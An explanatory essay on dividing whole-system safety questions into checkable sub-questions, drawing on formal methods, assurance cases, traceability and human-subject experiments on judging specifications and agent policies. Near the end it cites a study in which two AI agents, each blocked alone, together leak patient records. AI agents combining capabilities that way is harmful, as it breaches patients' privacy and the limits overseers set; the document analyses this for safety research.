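# Splitting whole-system safety questions into sub-questions people can answer

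## What splitting a safety question means

A safety question is whether a system, such as a delivery robot or an aircraft's control software, can run without causing harm. Splitting the question means replacing it with several smaller ones that people can check separately, then using those answers to work out the answer to the original. Engineers have worked this way for decades, and some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have adopted the approach more recently.

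Splitting a safety question is worth trying because people do badly when they face the whole question at once. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, gave 62 people sets of rules for a team playing capture the flag on a grid, and asked of each set whether every plan that obeyed it would win the game. More than half of the answers were wrong. Whether people read the rules as formulas, English text or a decision tree made no detectable difference, so dividing the question might help more than rewording it.

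### Properties of a whole system

That task was hard because a set of rules counted as valid only if every plan it allowed ended in a win. Validity here is a *whole-system property*, which must hold across everything the system may do. Another example is "No permitted behaviour causes harm".

One behaviour that ends in harm is enough to refute such a property, but even a thousand harmless behaviours don't establish it, because all the others remain unexamined. Siu and colleagues suspect that some of their participants looked for a single winning plan and stopped when they found it, which would answer a different and much easier question.

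People can rarely check every behaviour of a system. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, made this point about programs that run several processes at once, whose steps can interleave in too many orders to test. Two processes of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and two of twenty steps each in about 138 billion. The possible behaviours of a robot in a corridor full of people can't be counted so neatly, but there are also too many to test, so somebody has to argue that the unobserved ones are harmless too.

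### Safety and liveness

Lamport also separated two kinds of property that a correct program needs. A *safety* property states that something will not happen, such as a program putting a message into a full buffer. A *liveness* property states that something must happen, such as the program eventually finishing. Lamport later described safety as concerning what a program is allowed to do, and liveness as concerning what it must eventually do.

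A useful system needs both safety and liveness. A post in the newsletter Computer Things points out that a system that does nothing meets every safety property, because it never does anything bad. The capture-the-flag players had to avoid their opponents (safety) and bring a flag home (liveness).

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat one run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property P as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if every run it can produce lies in the set, so a single run outside P is enough to refute the claim. Their two definitions are then:

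- P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite opening stretch after which no continuation can bring it back into P. The "bad thing" happens at an identifiable point, and nothing later repairs it.
- P is a liveness property if every finite opening stretch has at least one continuation that lies in P. However long the "good thing" has failed to arrive, it still could.

They also proved that every property, in this sense, combines a safety property and a liveness property. So a question about a program's runs can always be split completely into "does it avoid the bad things?" and "does it eventually do the required things?"

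The distinction affects what evidence can show. A log of last week's journeys can prove that a robot hit someone, but not that a parcel will never arrive. Hospitals need deliveries by a deadline, though, and a rule that samples must arrive within thirty minutes is a safety property by Alpern and Schneider's definition, because a log can show the minute when a robot broke it. In ordinary speech, "safety" has the wider meaning of freedom from harm, and a blood sample that arrives too late can harm a patient just as a collision can.

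### Verification and validation

Engineers also distinguish *verification*, which means comparing a system with a written specification, from *validation*, which means judging whether the system does what people need. *Product Validation*, a chapter of NASA's systems engineering handbook, says that verification supplies evidence that a product meets every "shall" statement in its requirements. Validation compares the product with its users' expectations, in the setting where they will use it and, if possible, with those users operating it.

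A product can meet all its requirements and still fail validation. For example, a delivery robot that reliably meets a requirement to stop whenever someone comes within a metre would hardly move on a crowded ward. To avoid such surprises, NASA advises working out early how people will operate the system and continuing to talk to them during design.

Siu and colleagues gave their participants a validation task. The rules were in doubt, so nobody could answer by checking something against them. Verification is already partly split, because a requirements document lists items to check one by one, but for validation someone has to think of the sub-questions.

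### Splitting one question about a robot

Suppose a hospital has bought a robot that carries medicines and blood samples between the pharmacy, the wards and the laboratory. A committee must decide whether staff may switch it on. The question covers every journey the robot might make, past every patient, at any hour.

The committee writes a *split*, a set of sub-questions whose answers are supposed to settle the original question. It asks whether the robot stops before it touches a person in its path, whether it keeps away from the stairs, whether anyone except ward staff can open its drawers, and whether deliveries arrive on time. The question about stopping is still too large to answer directly, so the committee divides it again. It asks whether the scanner detects a wheelchair, a drip stand or a child on the floor, and whether the brakes stop a fully loaded robot within the distance the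 scanner covers. These two are *leaf questions*, which are not divided further. A person answers each one directly, in this case a technician with a tape measure.

The committee also needs a *recombination rule*, which turns the answers to the sub-questions into an answer to the original question. The obvious rule is to switch the robot on only if every answer is satisfactory. Another committee might add up estimated risks and compare the total with a limit. It might also accept nine good answers out of ten, but that would be a poor rule if the bad answer concerned the brakes.

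Now suppose that all the answers are satisfactory and the staff switch the robot on. A month later, the fire alarm sounds. The robot halts where it is, as its maker intended, but it is in a fire doorway. The technician made no mistake, but the committee had never asked about alarms. This is a *coverage gap*, something relevant to the original question that no sub-question covers.

The committee accepted an unsafe system. This error is a *false pass*, a term that also covers accepting a false claim. A *false alarm* is the opposite error, rejecting a safe system or a true claim. It would have happened if the robot had been safe but had gone unused for a year because the technician misread a measurement. Both errors need to be counted, because a reviewer who rejects everything never commits a false pass but is useless.

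### Three practices that divide questions

*Factored cognition* means solving a hard problem through many small tasks, each done by someone who sees little of the rest. Ought (2018), a non-profit, described it as a research project in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. One person receives a question in their own workspace and has perhaps fifteen minutes to work on it. They can pass sub-questions to other people, who work under the same limits and send back their answers. Researchers can record each step and train an AI system to imitate it, in the hope that the system will reason only in ways that people endorse. The sub-questions that aren't split any further can be tiny, such as the product of two small numbers or an upper bound for one quantity in a larger estimate, and the person who answers one may not know what the original question was.

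An *assurance case* is a structured argument that a system has some property, with claims divided into subclaims that rest on evidence. When the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2018; third version 2021), from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club, describes a common way of drawing one. In its example, the top claim is that a control system is acceptably safe to operate. The lowest-level claims include that one hazard no longer exists and that another will occur less than once in a million years, with formal verification and fault tree analysis as evidence. A person checking a claim at this level therefore judges whether a piece of evidence establishes something narrow. System developers write these cases, and independent assessors and certification authorities review them. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance in *Goal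 Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* allows such diagrams in the safety case for any system or equipment. A specification for health IT systems also covers assurance cases, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *ISO TS 81001-2-1:2025* (2025).

*Model Traceability* (2006) quotes Gotel and Finkelstein's definition of *requirements traceability* as "the ability to describe and follow the life of a requirement". Engineers do this by keeping *trace links*, which are recorded connections between items such as a hazard, a requirement, a piece of code and a test. NASA's *SWE-052* requires project managers to maintain these links in both directions. For the agency's more critical software, they run from hazards to requirements and from requirements through design to code and tests. The leaf questions are close to clerical, such as whether a hazard has a requirement or a requirement has a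 test. In a table of links, an empty cell can show that a test is missing, and an "orphan", such as code that no design element calls for, may not belong in the system. Certification guidelines in safety-critical fields prescribe trace links, as Rahimi and Cleland-Huang explain in a contribution to Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues (2017), *Grand Challenges of Traceability*. Enthusiasm for maintaining them is less consistent. When the organisers of a session at the meeting behind that publication asked how and when people update trace links, one answer was that someone unlucky does it before certification.

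### What has to go right

People can rely on a split's final answer only if they answer the leaf questions correctly, the leaves cover the original question, and the recombination rule combines the answers correctly. If any of these conditions fails, the final answer may still be right, but only by luck.

A short or narrow question can still be hard to answer. "Is the software free of faults?" is short, but it is itself a whole-system question. A narrow question can also be harder than a broad one if the person answering it lacks a fact from another part of the question tree. For example, a technician who does not know that the robot will carry oxygen cylinders may test the brakes with the wrong load and report a stopping distance that is accurate for the test but not for the robot in use.

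Coverage is harder to establish. Like the claim that the robot is safe, the claim that the questions cover everything that matters can be disproved by one missed hazard but can't be proved by any number of identified ones. The sample argument in the SCSC standard openly relies on the assumption that "All hazards have been identified", and the standard describes an assumption as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement". Trace links can show that a listed hazard has no requirement, but they can't reveal a hazard that nobody listed. A filled cell shows only that a test exists, and the test may be a bad one.

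Combining leaf answers can give a wrong result even when every answer is accurate. Suppose the robot's scanner fails to detect a person once in a thousand encounters, and its backup, a bumper switch, also fails once in a thousand. Multiplying these rates gives one double failure in a million encounters. But if the two devices share a battery that causes half of each device's failures, both fail together at least once in two thousand encounters, about five hundred times the multiplied rate. In its traceability guidance, NASA similarly warns that redundant spacecraft flight computers running the same software can all fail in the same way.

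Different kinds of evidence bear on different conditions. Experiments that show each judge a single step of an argument mainly test leaf answers, since someone else has already made the split. Experiments that leave a branch out of a list of possible causes test whether people notice a coverage gap. Project data on trace links also concern coverage, but only of items that somebody has written down. Accident inquiries and studies of assurance cases can bear on any of the three conditions. Because an inquiry starts from an accident, though, it reveals false passes and hardly ever false alarms.

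## Experiments on judging a whole specification

A *specification* is an exact statement of the rules a system must follow. Several research groups have measured how well people judge whole specifications, which gives a baseline for methods that split the judgment into sub-questions. One group also tried dividing the job into two stages.

Engineers often write specifications in formal logic so that a computer can check a system against them. Many researchers also claim that people can read these formulas. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim about *temporal logic*, the branch of logic that deals with when things happen. None of the 25 reported an experiment in which anyone except the authors tried to interpret the formulas.

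### A formula read aloud

The capture-the-flag players read rules in *signal temporal logic* (STL), a language for stating how measurable quantities must behave during given periods. Two of its symbols matter most here. G, for "globally", means that something holds at every moment of a period, and F, for "finally", means that it holds at least once. A rule for a robot on a grid might look like this:

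G[0,30](d > 1) ∧ F[0,30](goal)

The variable d is the distance in squares to the nearest guard, and ∧ means "and". In English, the formula means "At every step from 0 to 30 the robot is more than one square from any guard, and at some step from 0 to 30 it is on the goal."

If the robot wins by reaching the goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a guard, every path that obeys the formula wins, so the formula is valid. If the first pair of numbers were [0,20] instead, many paths that obey the formula would still win, but the formula would also allow the robot to come within one square of a guard at step 25 on its way to the goal. A single such path makes the formula invalid, and a reader who imagines a sensible robot will easily miss it.

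### The capture-the-flag experiment

Siu and colleagues recruited volunteers from the general public through a university research pool, and wrote to research groups in *formal methods*, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. Everyone first learned the game and the notation, with practice questions and feedback. They then judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. Each case combined a starting position with a specification for the blue team. Any red opponents stayed still.

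Participants chose one of three answers: the specification was valid, invalid because no plan could satisfy it, or invalid because some plan that satisfied it would lose. The researchers paid participants $5 for taking part and 67 cents for each correct answer, with a bonus for the best scores.

The average score was 13.6 out of 30, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. This was better than the one third expected from picking among the three answers at random, but worse than the 50% or so expected from answering "valid" every time, since half of the 60 cases were valid.

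Accuracy did not depend detectably on whether people read a formula, indented English text or a decision tree, although they said afterwards that they preferred the English text. Complexity had no detectable effect either. The specifications contained 17 to 49 symbols and had two to four levels of nesting, and the longer ones produced only slightly more errors, a trend too weak to count as a finding. These results don't show that breaking a specification into shorter pieces won't help, because people judging even the shortest specification still had to answer a question about every possible plan.

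### Affirmation bias

Participants judged valid specifications correctly more often than incorrectly, but they were wrong more often than right about specifications that allowed a losing plan. The gap between right and wrong answers was 0.82 standard deviations for valid specifications and 1.12 in the other direction for those that allowed a losing plan. Siu and colleagues call this an *affirmation bias*, a tendency to judge a specification valid whether or not it is.

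This is the more dangerous direction in safety work because it leads to false passes. However, not every error on a losing specification was a false pass. A participant could also reject the specification for a bad reason, by wrongly answering that no plan existed.

One possible cause is that people take longer to process negative than positive information and tend to avoid the effort. Another is that some participants stopped at the first winning plan. The conditions of the experiment may also have contributed. Participants did not know how often specifications in this game were valid, and wrongly passing a bad one had no worse consequences for them than wrongly rejecting a good one. A hospital committee would know something about the record of similar robots and would face far worse consequences from a false pass.

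Familiarity with formal methods correlated only weakly with higher scores (0.28), and scores varied widely among the 13 people who rated themselves as familiar. These 13 were highly confident, and their confidence did not differ detectably between right and wrong answers. The other 49 were more confident when they were right, but only by about an eighth of a standard deviation. So a manager could not use the judges' confidence to decide which verdicts to recheck. Siu and colleagues point out that specialists rarely check specifications by hand in this way, and suggest that experience of breaking rules may be more useful than experience of writing them. They mention auditing and quality assurance as models for training.

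### Drawing example paths before deciding

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), including Siu, followed up with *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, which tested whether people would judge better if they first had to produce examples. Their game had one blue robot, which won if it reached a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of a guard. Fifty-five adults took part, but the scores exclude four who thought aloud. Each person judged ten specifications, this time as either valid or invalid.

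Two of the three groups had to draw paths on the map before answering. They needed three paths that obeyed the rules and won to answer "valid", or one that obeyed the rules and lost to answer "invalid". In the feedback group, a program checked each path and rejected any that broke the rules. The no-feedback group could submit any path. The control group only had to answer, although they had scratch paper and some may have sketched paths anyway.

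This procedure is a partial split. It replaces one question about all paths with smaller questions about whether a single path obeys the rules and whether it wins. The rule for combining the answers is sound when the verdict is "invalid", because one losing path that obeys the rules proves a specification invalid, but three winning paths are only weak evidence that it is valid.

| Group | People analysed | People excluded for giving up | Accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) | Average time |
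|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 13 | 4 | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Paths, no feedback | 15 | 3 | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Paths with feedback | 15 | 1 | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than chance, but the differences between them were not significant. Drawing paths roughly doubled the time people spent but did not detectably improve accuracy.

That is a weaker claim than saying it brought no gain. Each person answered ten questions, so the five-point difference between the feedback group and the control group comes to half a question per person. A rough calculation from the table gives a 95% interval for that difference of about 6 points worse to 16 points better. A benefit of ten points would matter to anyone checking robots, and an experiment of this size could easily miss it.

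The exclusions may also have hidden a benefit of feedback. After seeing how participants behaved, Hurley and colleagues decided who had given up, using different criteria for different groups. They removed nearly a quarter of the control group but only one person from the feedback group. If people who give up tend to score badly, removing more of them from the control group made that group look better than it was.

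The rise from 45% to 65% between these two experiments does not show that people improved. The first experiment offered three answers and the second offered two, so guessing alone would give different scores. Subtracting the guessing rate would not solve this, because people who lean towards "valid" do not guess evenly. The games, specifications and participants also differed. The affirmation bias did not reappear in the second experiment, where accuracy did not detectably depend on whether a specification was valid. But the experiment had so few people and questions that this is weak evidence against the bias.

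### What the paths revealed

The paths are more informative than the scores. The instructions asked only for paths that obeyed the rules, and such a path always existed, but 34% of the paths submitted by the no-feedback group broke the rules and so were not evidence. Some missed a time limit by one step, others ignored part of the specification, and a few were too short to mean anything.

In the feedback group, the program rejected 108 of 506 paths, so participants could build their answers only on paths that obeyed the rules. They still reached only 67%. This suggests that people had more trouble choosing which paths to look at than checking single paths.

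A comparison of valid and invalid specifications supports the same conclusion. When a specification was valid, people who answered correctly were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it, but when it was invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have done so. Those who accepted an invalid specification had probably found three winning paths and never considered the losing one, so their small answers were correct but left a coverage gap. Some of those who correctly rejected a specification gave a faulty reason, citing a losing path that the rules forbade.

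Hurley and colleagues warn that producing examples may make people focus on a few possibilities when the question is about all of them. They suggest that software could instead show people edge cases, such as paths that only just satisfy the rules. STL suits this because it can measure how narrowly a path satisfies a formula.

Some participants found a better method on their own. Six described, in some form, the two ways the robot could fail, which were getting caught by a guard and not reaching the goal. One wrote, "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged." If the rules gave such a robot no way to get caught, this participant then checked whether it could still fail to reach the goal within the 30-step limit.

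This is a split into safety and liveness, though strictly speaking a deadline makes the second part a safety property too. With this split, a judge who imagines a helpful robot looks for a way to win, while one who imagines a robot that wants to lose looks for a counterexample that would settle the question. No group in either experiment was told to work this way, so nobody knows whether it improves accuracy. The same game can be split on paper so that the answers to the parts do logically settle the whole question, but this doesn't show how well people would answer the parts.

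### Judging a single run

Researchers have studied questions about single runs for longer. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied *linear temporal logic* (LTL), a simpler relative of STL that orders events without giving them clock times. They began after two of them attended a robotics talk where the speaker made a mistake in explaining LTL and nobody in the audience noticed, though some of them knew the logic.

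Their main surveys covered 57 students in a logic course, 29 researchers who had used LTL before, and 11 later students who thought aloud. In one kind of question, participants saw a formula and a *trace*, a state-by-state record of a single run, and said whether the trace satisfied the formula. Of the 513 answers from the 57 students, 64, or about one in eight, showed a misconception.

People made more mistakes when they had to say what a formula meant in general. They got between 15% and 24% of translations from LTL into English wrong, depending on the group. When translating from English into LTL, the researchers got 28% wrong and both groups of students got 47% wrong.

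Some of these mistakes would be serious in a safety rule. The most common one in writing formulas was to leave out "always". An LTL formula with no word of this kind applies only to the first moment, so a rule that a robot is not touching anyone would permit a collision one step later. Another common mistake was to misread "until". The formula "the door stays shut until the train stops" requires the train to stop eventually, but half of the 57 students showed signs of believing that the door could stay shut for ever without the train stopping, which drops the liveness half of the requirement.

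A third mistake resembles the search for a single winning plan. Under one formula, whenever a red light is on, it must go off in the next state and come back on in the one after. Several people translated this as "red blinks for ever", but a light that never comes on also satisfies the formula. Greenman and colleagues suspected a kind of confirmation bias, and thought people might avoid it if asked to give one trace that satisfied the formula and one that did not. Hurley and colleagues later tried something close to this and detected no improvement.

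Siu and colleagues reanalysed the yes-or-no answers, separating traces that satisfied their formula from traces that broke it. In every group, people were right significantly more often than wrong on both kinds of trace, except for one of the two smaller groups on traces that broke the formula. The 57 students also seemed to find such traces harder. So a milder affirmation bias may affect even questions about a single run.

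People judged single traces better than they judged whole specifications in capture the flag. The narrower question may explain the difference, which would support splitting, but the trace questions also had two possible answers instead of three, and everyone who answered them had studied or used LTL. Siu and colleagues report that students in an older study of the specification language Z correctly interpreted 89% of individual symbols, 79% of logical implications, and 63% of incomplete operations. The students did better on smaller items, but this comparison has a similar weakness, because recognising a symbol is also a different kind of task from working out what an operation does.

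The follow-up paper *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, which draws on five sets of survey data from three years, reports several mistakes even among experts.

### The same bias in code review

The closest recent parallel to the capture-the-flag result is *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026). The study tested 86 Python programmers on *assertions* written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code that specifies what must be true of a program's output. It counted as correct only if it held for every valid input to a working program, so these programmers too were judging a claim about all cases.

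Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 in both cases, and experience did not predict accuracy. For one function that returns the elements two lists have in common, 92% recognised the correct assertion and only 10% caught the incorrect one. People who caught an error took 123 seconds on average, while those who missed it took 97.

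The study was designed to test whether comments in plain English help. The researchers did not expect the bias towards acceptance and explored it afterwards. The comments gave no overall benefit, just as translating STL into English had not helped. Comments that left out one of an assertion's conditions were worse than complete ones, and they made people more confident than having no comment did. The bias may partly reflect trust in AI-generated code, but that would not explain the results from capture the flag.

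Ten more programmers each worked through five assertions while thinking aloud. In 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion incorrect, they worked through an example on which it failed. But in 14 of those 18, they already suspected an error and used the example to confirm it. Counterexamples seldom raised the initial doubt, which may be why programmers so often accept plausible but wrong assertions.

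These sessions also provide weak evidence in favour of splitting. Five of the assertions had been easy in the main experiment, where at least 75% of people judged them correctly. For four of these five, every programmer who thought aloud about the assertion compared it with the function's description clause by clause, in effect splitting the judgement into one question per clause. However, Kaufman and colleagues did not assign anyone to compare clauses, and an assertion that closely matches its description may be easy to judge by any method. The sessions also covered only five functions, the three with the widest gap in accuracy between the correct and the incorrect assertion and the two with the narrowest.

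### Predicting what a robot or game-playing agent will do

Other studies ask people to understand a *policy*, the rule by which a robot or other agent chooses its action in each situation. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two ways to score this understanding, by having people predict the agent's next action or name its overall goal. Sub-goals lie between the two and would be useful to ask about, but the paper identifies no objective way to determine an agent's true sub-goal.

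In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) used the second method. They trained agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with one of four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. A hundred people then saw explanations of an agent's decision at one moment and picked its goal from the four. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. People were right 53% of the time after watching a video of the agent's behavior in a similar situation, 35% after seeing the agent's predicted rewards, 29% after reading a sentence describing its next action, and 22.5% after seeing a heat map of what had influenced that action.

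People given either of the two explanations that covered only the next action did about as well as they would have by guessing. Even true information about one step of an agent's behaviour may reveal very little about the whole policy. People's ratings of how well they understood an explanation also did not correlate with their accuracy, and those who read the sentence about the next action were *less* accurate when they felt more confident.

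One result resembles the case of the participant with the suicidal robot. After reading about the next action, people chose "survive" 144 times and "lose a life" only 86 times, although each was the right answer 100 times. Towers and colleagues suggest that people prefer not to believe an agent is trying to die, but say this needs more research. If they are right, people who check a policy may start by assuming that the agent means well.

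Showing people mistakes is one way to challenge that assumption. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) taught 39 people how two simulated robots chose their routes. Some had to explain their predictions, and others had to find and correct the error in a wrong route. Neither exercise significantly changed how well people predicted new routes, either immediately or when 30 of them returned a day or so later. Narayan suggests that both exercises improved retention, because those two groups did slightly better on the later test while the control group did slightly worse. But that difference was not significant either, and only 8 to 12 people in each group returned.

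Results are more promising when people ask their own questions. Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) built *ASQ-IT*, a tool that searches recordings of an agent for clips that match a query. A user might ask for clips in which a car starts in lane 1, ends in lane 4 and stays behind another car throughout. Users choose from drop-down menus and never see the temporal logic formula that the tool generates. Forty people without training in logic tried to match queries with clips and descriptions, and about 90% succeeded on four of the six questions. In nearly all the errors, people either confused being behind a car with being in front of one or ignored the condition on what happened between the start and the end. The second error is worrying for safety because a rule such as "never touch a pedestrian" is a condition on everything in between.

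In a second study, people with some knowledge of AI looked for faults in an agent, and those who could ask questions did better than those who watched a fixed selection of clips. They could form a suspicion, test it and drop it if the clips contradicted it. Each query is much easier to answer than the question of whether the agent drives safely, but the user still has to think of the right ones among the about 30,000 that the driving game's menus allow. The tool also searches only what the agent has already done. If someone searches for a kind of crash and no clip appears, the recordings contain no crash of that kind, but the agent may still cause one later.

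## When local answers settle the whole question

A split is *exact* if correct leaf answers always lead to the correct answer to the original question. Exactness is a logical property, so one can check it without recruiting people to answer the questions.

### An exact split of the grid game

The game from the path-drawing experiment is small enough to work through. An agent must reach a goal within 30 steps and never come within one space of a guard. Suppose two guards, A and B, stand still, and the game runs for all 30 steps even if the agent arrives early. A set of rules limits which paths the agent may take, and the question is whether the agent wins on every permitted path.

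Write R for the set of paths that the rules permit, S for the set of paths that keep clear of both guards throughout, and L for the set of paths that reach the goal by step 30. A path wins if it belongs to both S and L, so the question is whether all of R lies in the overlap of S and L. It splits into a safety question and a liveness question:

R ⊆ S ∩ L exactly when R ⊆ S and R ⊆ L

Every permitted path is safe and on time exactly when every permitted path is safe and every permitted path is on time. The rest of the split repeats this step. Keeping clear of the guards means keeping clear of both A and B, so the safety question becomes one question for each guard. Keeping clear of A for the whole game means doing so during steps 0 to 10, steps 11 to 20 and steps 21 to 30, so each guard's question becomes three. This gives six leaf questions about safety and one about reaching the goal, and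 the recombination rule accepts the rules of the game only if all seven answers are "yes".

This split is exact because the windows cover every step from 0 to 30. Overlapping windows would also work, though some steps would be checked more than once. If the windows missed even one step, the split would fail, because a path might touch a guard's zone only at that step.

The liveness question does not divide by time in the same way, because a path can meet the step 30 deadline by reaching the goal in any of the three windows. Asking of each window whether every permitted path arrives during it, and accepting the rules if any answer is "yes", can raise a false alarm. If one path arrives at step 8 and another at step 25, both are on time, but all three correct answers are "no". Asking whether every path that has not arrived by step 20 arrives during steps 21 to 30 would be exact, but it only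 rewords the original liveness question.

### True answers that add up to a false pass

The faulty rules from the earlier example keep the agent clear of the guards only until step 20 but still require it to reach the goal by step 30. A reviewer reads them and writes three sub-questions. Does every permitted path keep clear of A during steps 0 to 20? Does every permitted path keep clear of B during those steps? Does every permitted path reach the goal by step 30?

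The correct answer to all three is "yes", so the reviewer accepts the rules, even though they let the agent pass right beside a guard at step 25. More careful judges would not have helped, because every answer was true. The reviewer should have taken the questions from the definition of winning but took them from the rules under review, so the checklist repeated the rules' error. A question about steps 21 to 30 would have received a "no".

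In the game, anyone can check for such a gap, because the steps have numbers and the map shows every guard. Engineers rarely have a list like that. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015), Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, gives the example of arguing that part of an aircraft is safe in the air, on the ground and in transition between them. The split is exact only if there are no other modes. Rushby thinks engineers should justify that assumption, for instance by citing how they looked for hazards, but he accepts that nobody can be certain they missed nothing. He still wants them to state each step of the argument as a strict deduction with a fixed list of conditions, so that reviewers know what the argument depends on and can challenge it.

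### Seven questions about the same paths

The split gives a judge a shorter condition to check against the same list of paths. If the agent can stay put or move in any of four directions, there are up to 5³⁰ sequences of moves, or more than 900 billion billion. The rules exclude some of them, but a question about guard A during steps 21 to 30 still concerns all the rest, because where the agent can be at step 21 depends on all its earlier moves. The split therefore replaces one search through the permitted paths with seven searches through the same paths. Each search has a narrower target, such as a path that strays near guard A late in the game. A person may find that easier to imagine, but this is a guess about psychology that the logic of the split neither supports nor contradicts.

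Asking for one losing path changes the work more. "Does some permitted path lose?" reverses the original question, but a single example settles it if the answer is "yes". Finding the example may still take a long search, but checking it does not. A judge confirms that the path obeys the rules, compares its 31 positions with two guards (62 comparisons), and sees whether it reaches the goal. If nobody finds an example, the judge still has to search all the paths.

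Asking whether one given path is acceptable removes the need to search. A computer can answer this question, and Hurley and colleagues used a program that did half of the check by testing whether participants' paths obeyed the rules. But Siu and colleagues think someone in charge of a robot is more likely to review its rules than to go through paths one by one, so the easiest question to answer may not be the one people need answered.

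An extra fact can make the search smaller. Suppose somebody proves that every permitted path is in the east half of the grid at step 20. A judge can then ignore the first 20 steps and ask whether any ten-step continuation from a square in the east half comes too close to a guard. That leaves fewer than ten million sequences of moves from each starting square. The judge may raise a false alarm, because a dangerous continuation may start from a square that no permitted path occupies at step 20. Someone also has to prove the fact about the east half, which adds a leaf question about the first 20 steps.

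### Assumptions and guarantees between components

Engineers use the same technique to divide a system into components. In *assume-guarantee reasoning*, they prove that a component has one property (the guarantee) as long as its surroundings have another (the assumption). They need the assumption because no component behaves as intended in a sufficiently hostile environment (Abadi and Lamport, 1995, *Conjoining Specifications*). For example, a circuit designed for inputs of 0 and 1 may do anything if a wire carries a voltage halfway between them.

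In the simplest version, engineers prove that the first component has property P if its surroundings have property A, and then prove that the second component has property A whatever the first one does. The two together therefore have property P. This rule is sound, meaning that it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. It is also complete, meaning that a suitable A exists whenever the conclusion is true, because A can always be a full description of the second component. A full description saves no work, though, so a useful assumption must be much smaller than the component and still strong enough to prove P. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) calls finding such an assumption by hand "highly non-trivial".

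Abadi and Lamport show how little a person may need to assume about one part of a program to check another. Their example finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a and b, by repeated subtraction. One process subtracts b from a whenever a is larger, and the other subtracts a from b whenever b is larger. In a more realistic version, the first process copies b and subtracts the copy a moment later, which gives a wrong result if b has changed in the meantime. To check the first process, a person needs to know only that the other doesn't change b while a is larger.

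In that program each process relies on the other, which makes the reasoning circular. Whether such circularity is harmless depends on the kind of property. Suppose the agent in the grid game has a planner, which chooses each move, and a locator, which tracks the current square by counting moves from the start. As long as the locator has been right so far, the planner makes only legal moves, of one square or none, and keeps clear of the guards. The locator is right as long as all earlier moves were legal. Neither can fail first, because the locator's first wrong report would require an earlier illegal move, and the planner's first bad move would require a wrong report. The locator starts with the right square, so both guarantees hold for the whole game.

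Circular reasoning about liveness can fail. Suppose the planner will eventually move the agent if the locator eventually reports that it is ready, and the locator will eventually report that it is ready if the agent eventually moves, because it needs some movement to calibrate itself. These statements can both be true even if the agent never moves.

Abadi and Lamport reduce the problem to two processes that each copy the other's variable, with both variables starting at 0. Each process keeps its variable at 0 if the other does, and both variables do stay at 0. Each process also eventually sets its variable to 1 if the other does, yet neither variable ever reaches 1. A process would break "always 0" at a particular moment, so one of the two would have to do it first. Abadi and Lamport call failures like never reaching 1 "sins of omission", which happen at no particular moment.

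Abadi and Lamport fix this by requiring each component's guarantee to hold for at least one step longer than its assumption. The simpler wording, "if the assumption holds, so does the guarantee", would excuse a component that breaks its guarantee now if its surroundings break the assumption later. Suppose the two components of the motionless agent had to act by step 5. Both guarantees and both assumptions would fail together at that step. Neither guarantee would outlast its assumption, so each component would fail its own check before anyone combined the two results.

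Caution about circular reasoning can leave true claims unproved. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* examines several sound rules that engineers have used successfully on large systems and finds that they miss some true claims, typically ones about liveness. A reviewer who accepted only what such a rule could prove would sometimes reject a system that works.

### Leveson's argument that safety belongs to the system

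Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has long argued that nobody can find safety by examining a system's parts one at a time. In *Engineering a Safer World*, she writes that "Safety is a system property, not a component property" (quoted in *System safety engineering*, 2014). She means that safety is *emergent*, arising from the way the parts interact.

Leveson (2026), in *Safety-III*, identifies three assumptions behind the usual practice of taking a system apart to study it: that studying each component and combining the results is enough to understand the whole, that separating the components does not distort the property of interest, and that the interactions between components are fairly simple and completely known. She thinks these assumptions seldom hold for hospitals and other systems in which people and machines depend closely on one another.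 Even if a laboratory analyses blood correctly and a doctor treats patients correctly, the two together have a hazard that neither has alone: a result can get lost or garbled between them, perhaps in an electronic record, and a patient can be harmed.

Leveson also warns against treating reliability as safety. A gun that fires every time someone pulls the trigger is equally reliable in an empty desert and in a crowded shopping centre, but firing it is safe only in the desert. A leaf question about whether a component works as designed may therefore omit the most important information, which is where people will use it and with what else.

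*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two AI agents can reach a forbidden capability together even when neither can reach it alone. The smallest case needs three capabilities, two of which unlock the third only in combination. For example, one agent might read patients' records but be unable to send messages outside the hospital, while another can send messages but not read records. The answer to "Can this agent leak a record?" is no for each agent, yet together they can leak one. The paper concludes that checking components individually before combining them gives no formal guarantee about the system, however well designed the components are.

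That conclusion holds when the leaf questions cover only whether each component is safe by itself. They can also cover what the components may pass to each other. In the example, asking whether the first agent can hand a record to the second would expose the leak. In *Composition of Critical Properties*, Rushby accepts much of Leveson's premise. He remarks that no single component makes an aeroplane safe but one can easily make it unsafe, which is why the US aviation regulator certifies whole aircraft, engines and propellers and looks at other components only as part of them. He wants an alternative to examining everything in context because that is becoming "ruinously expensive".

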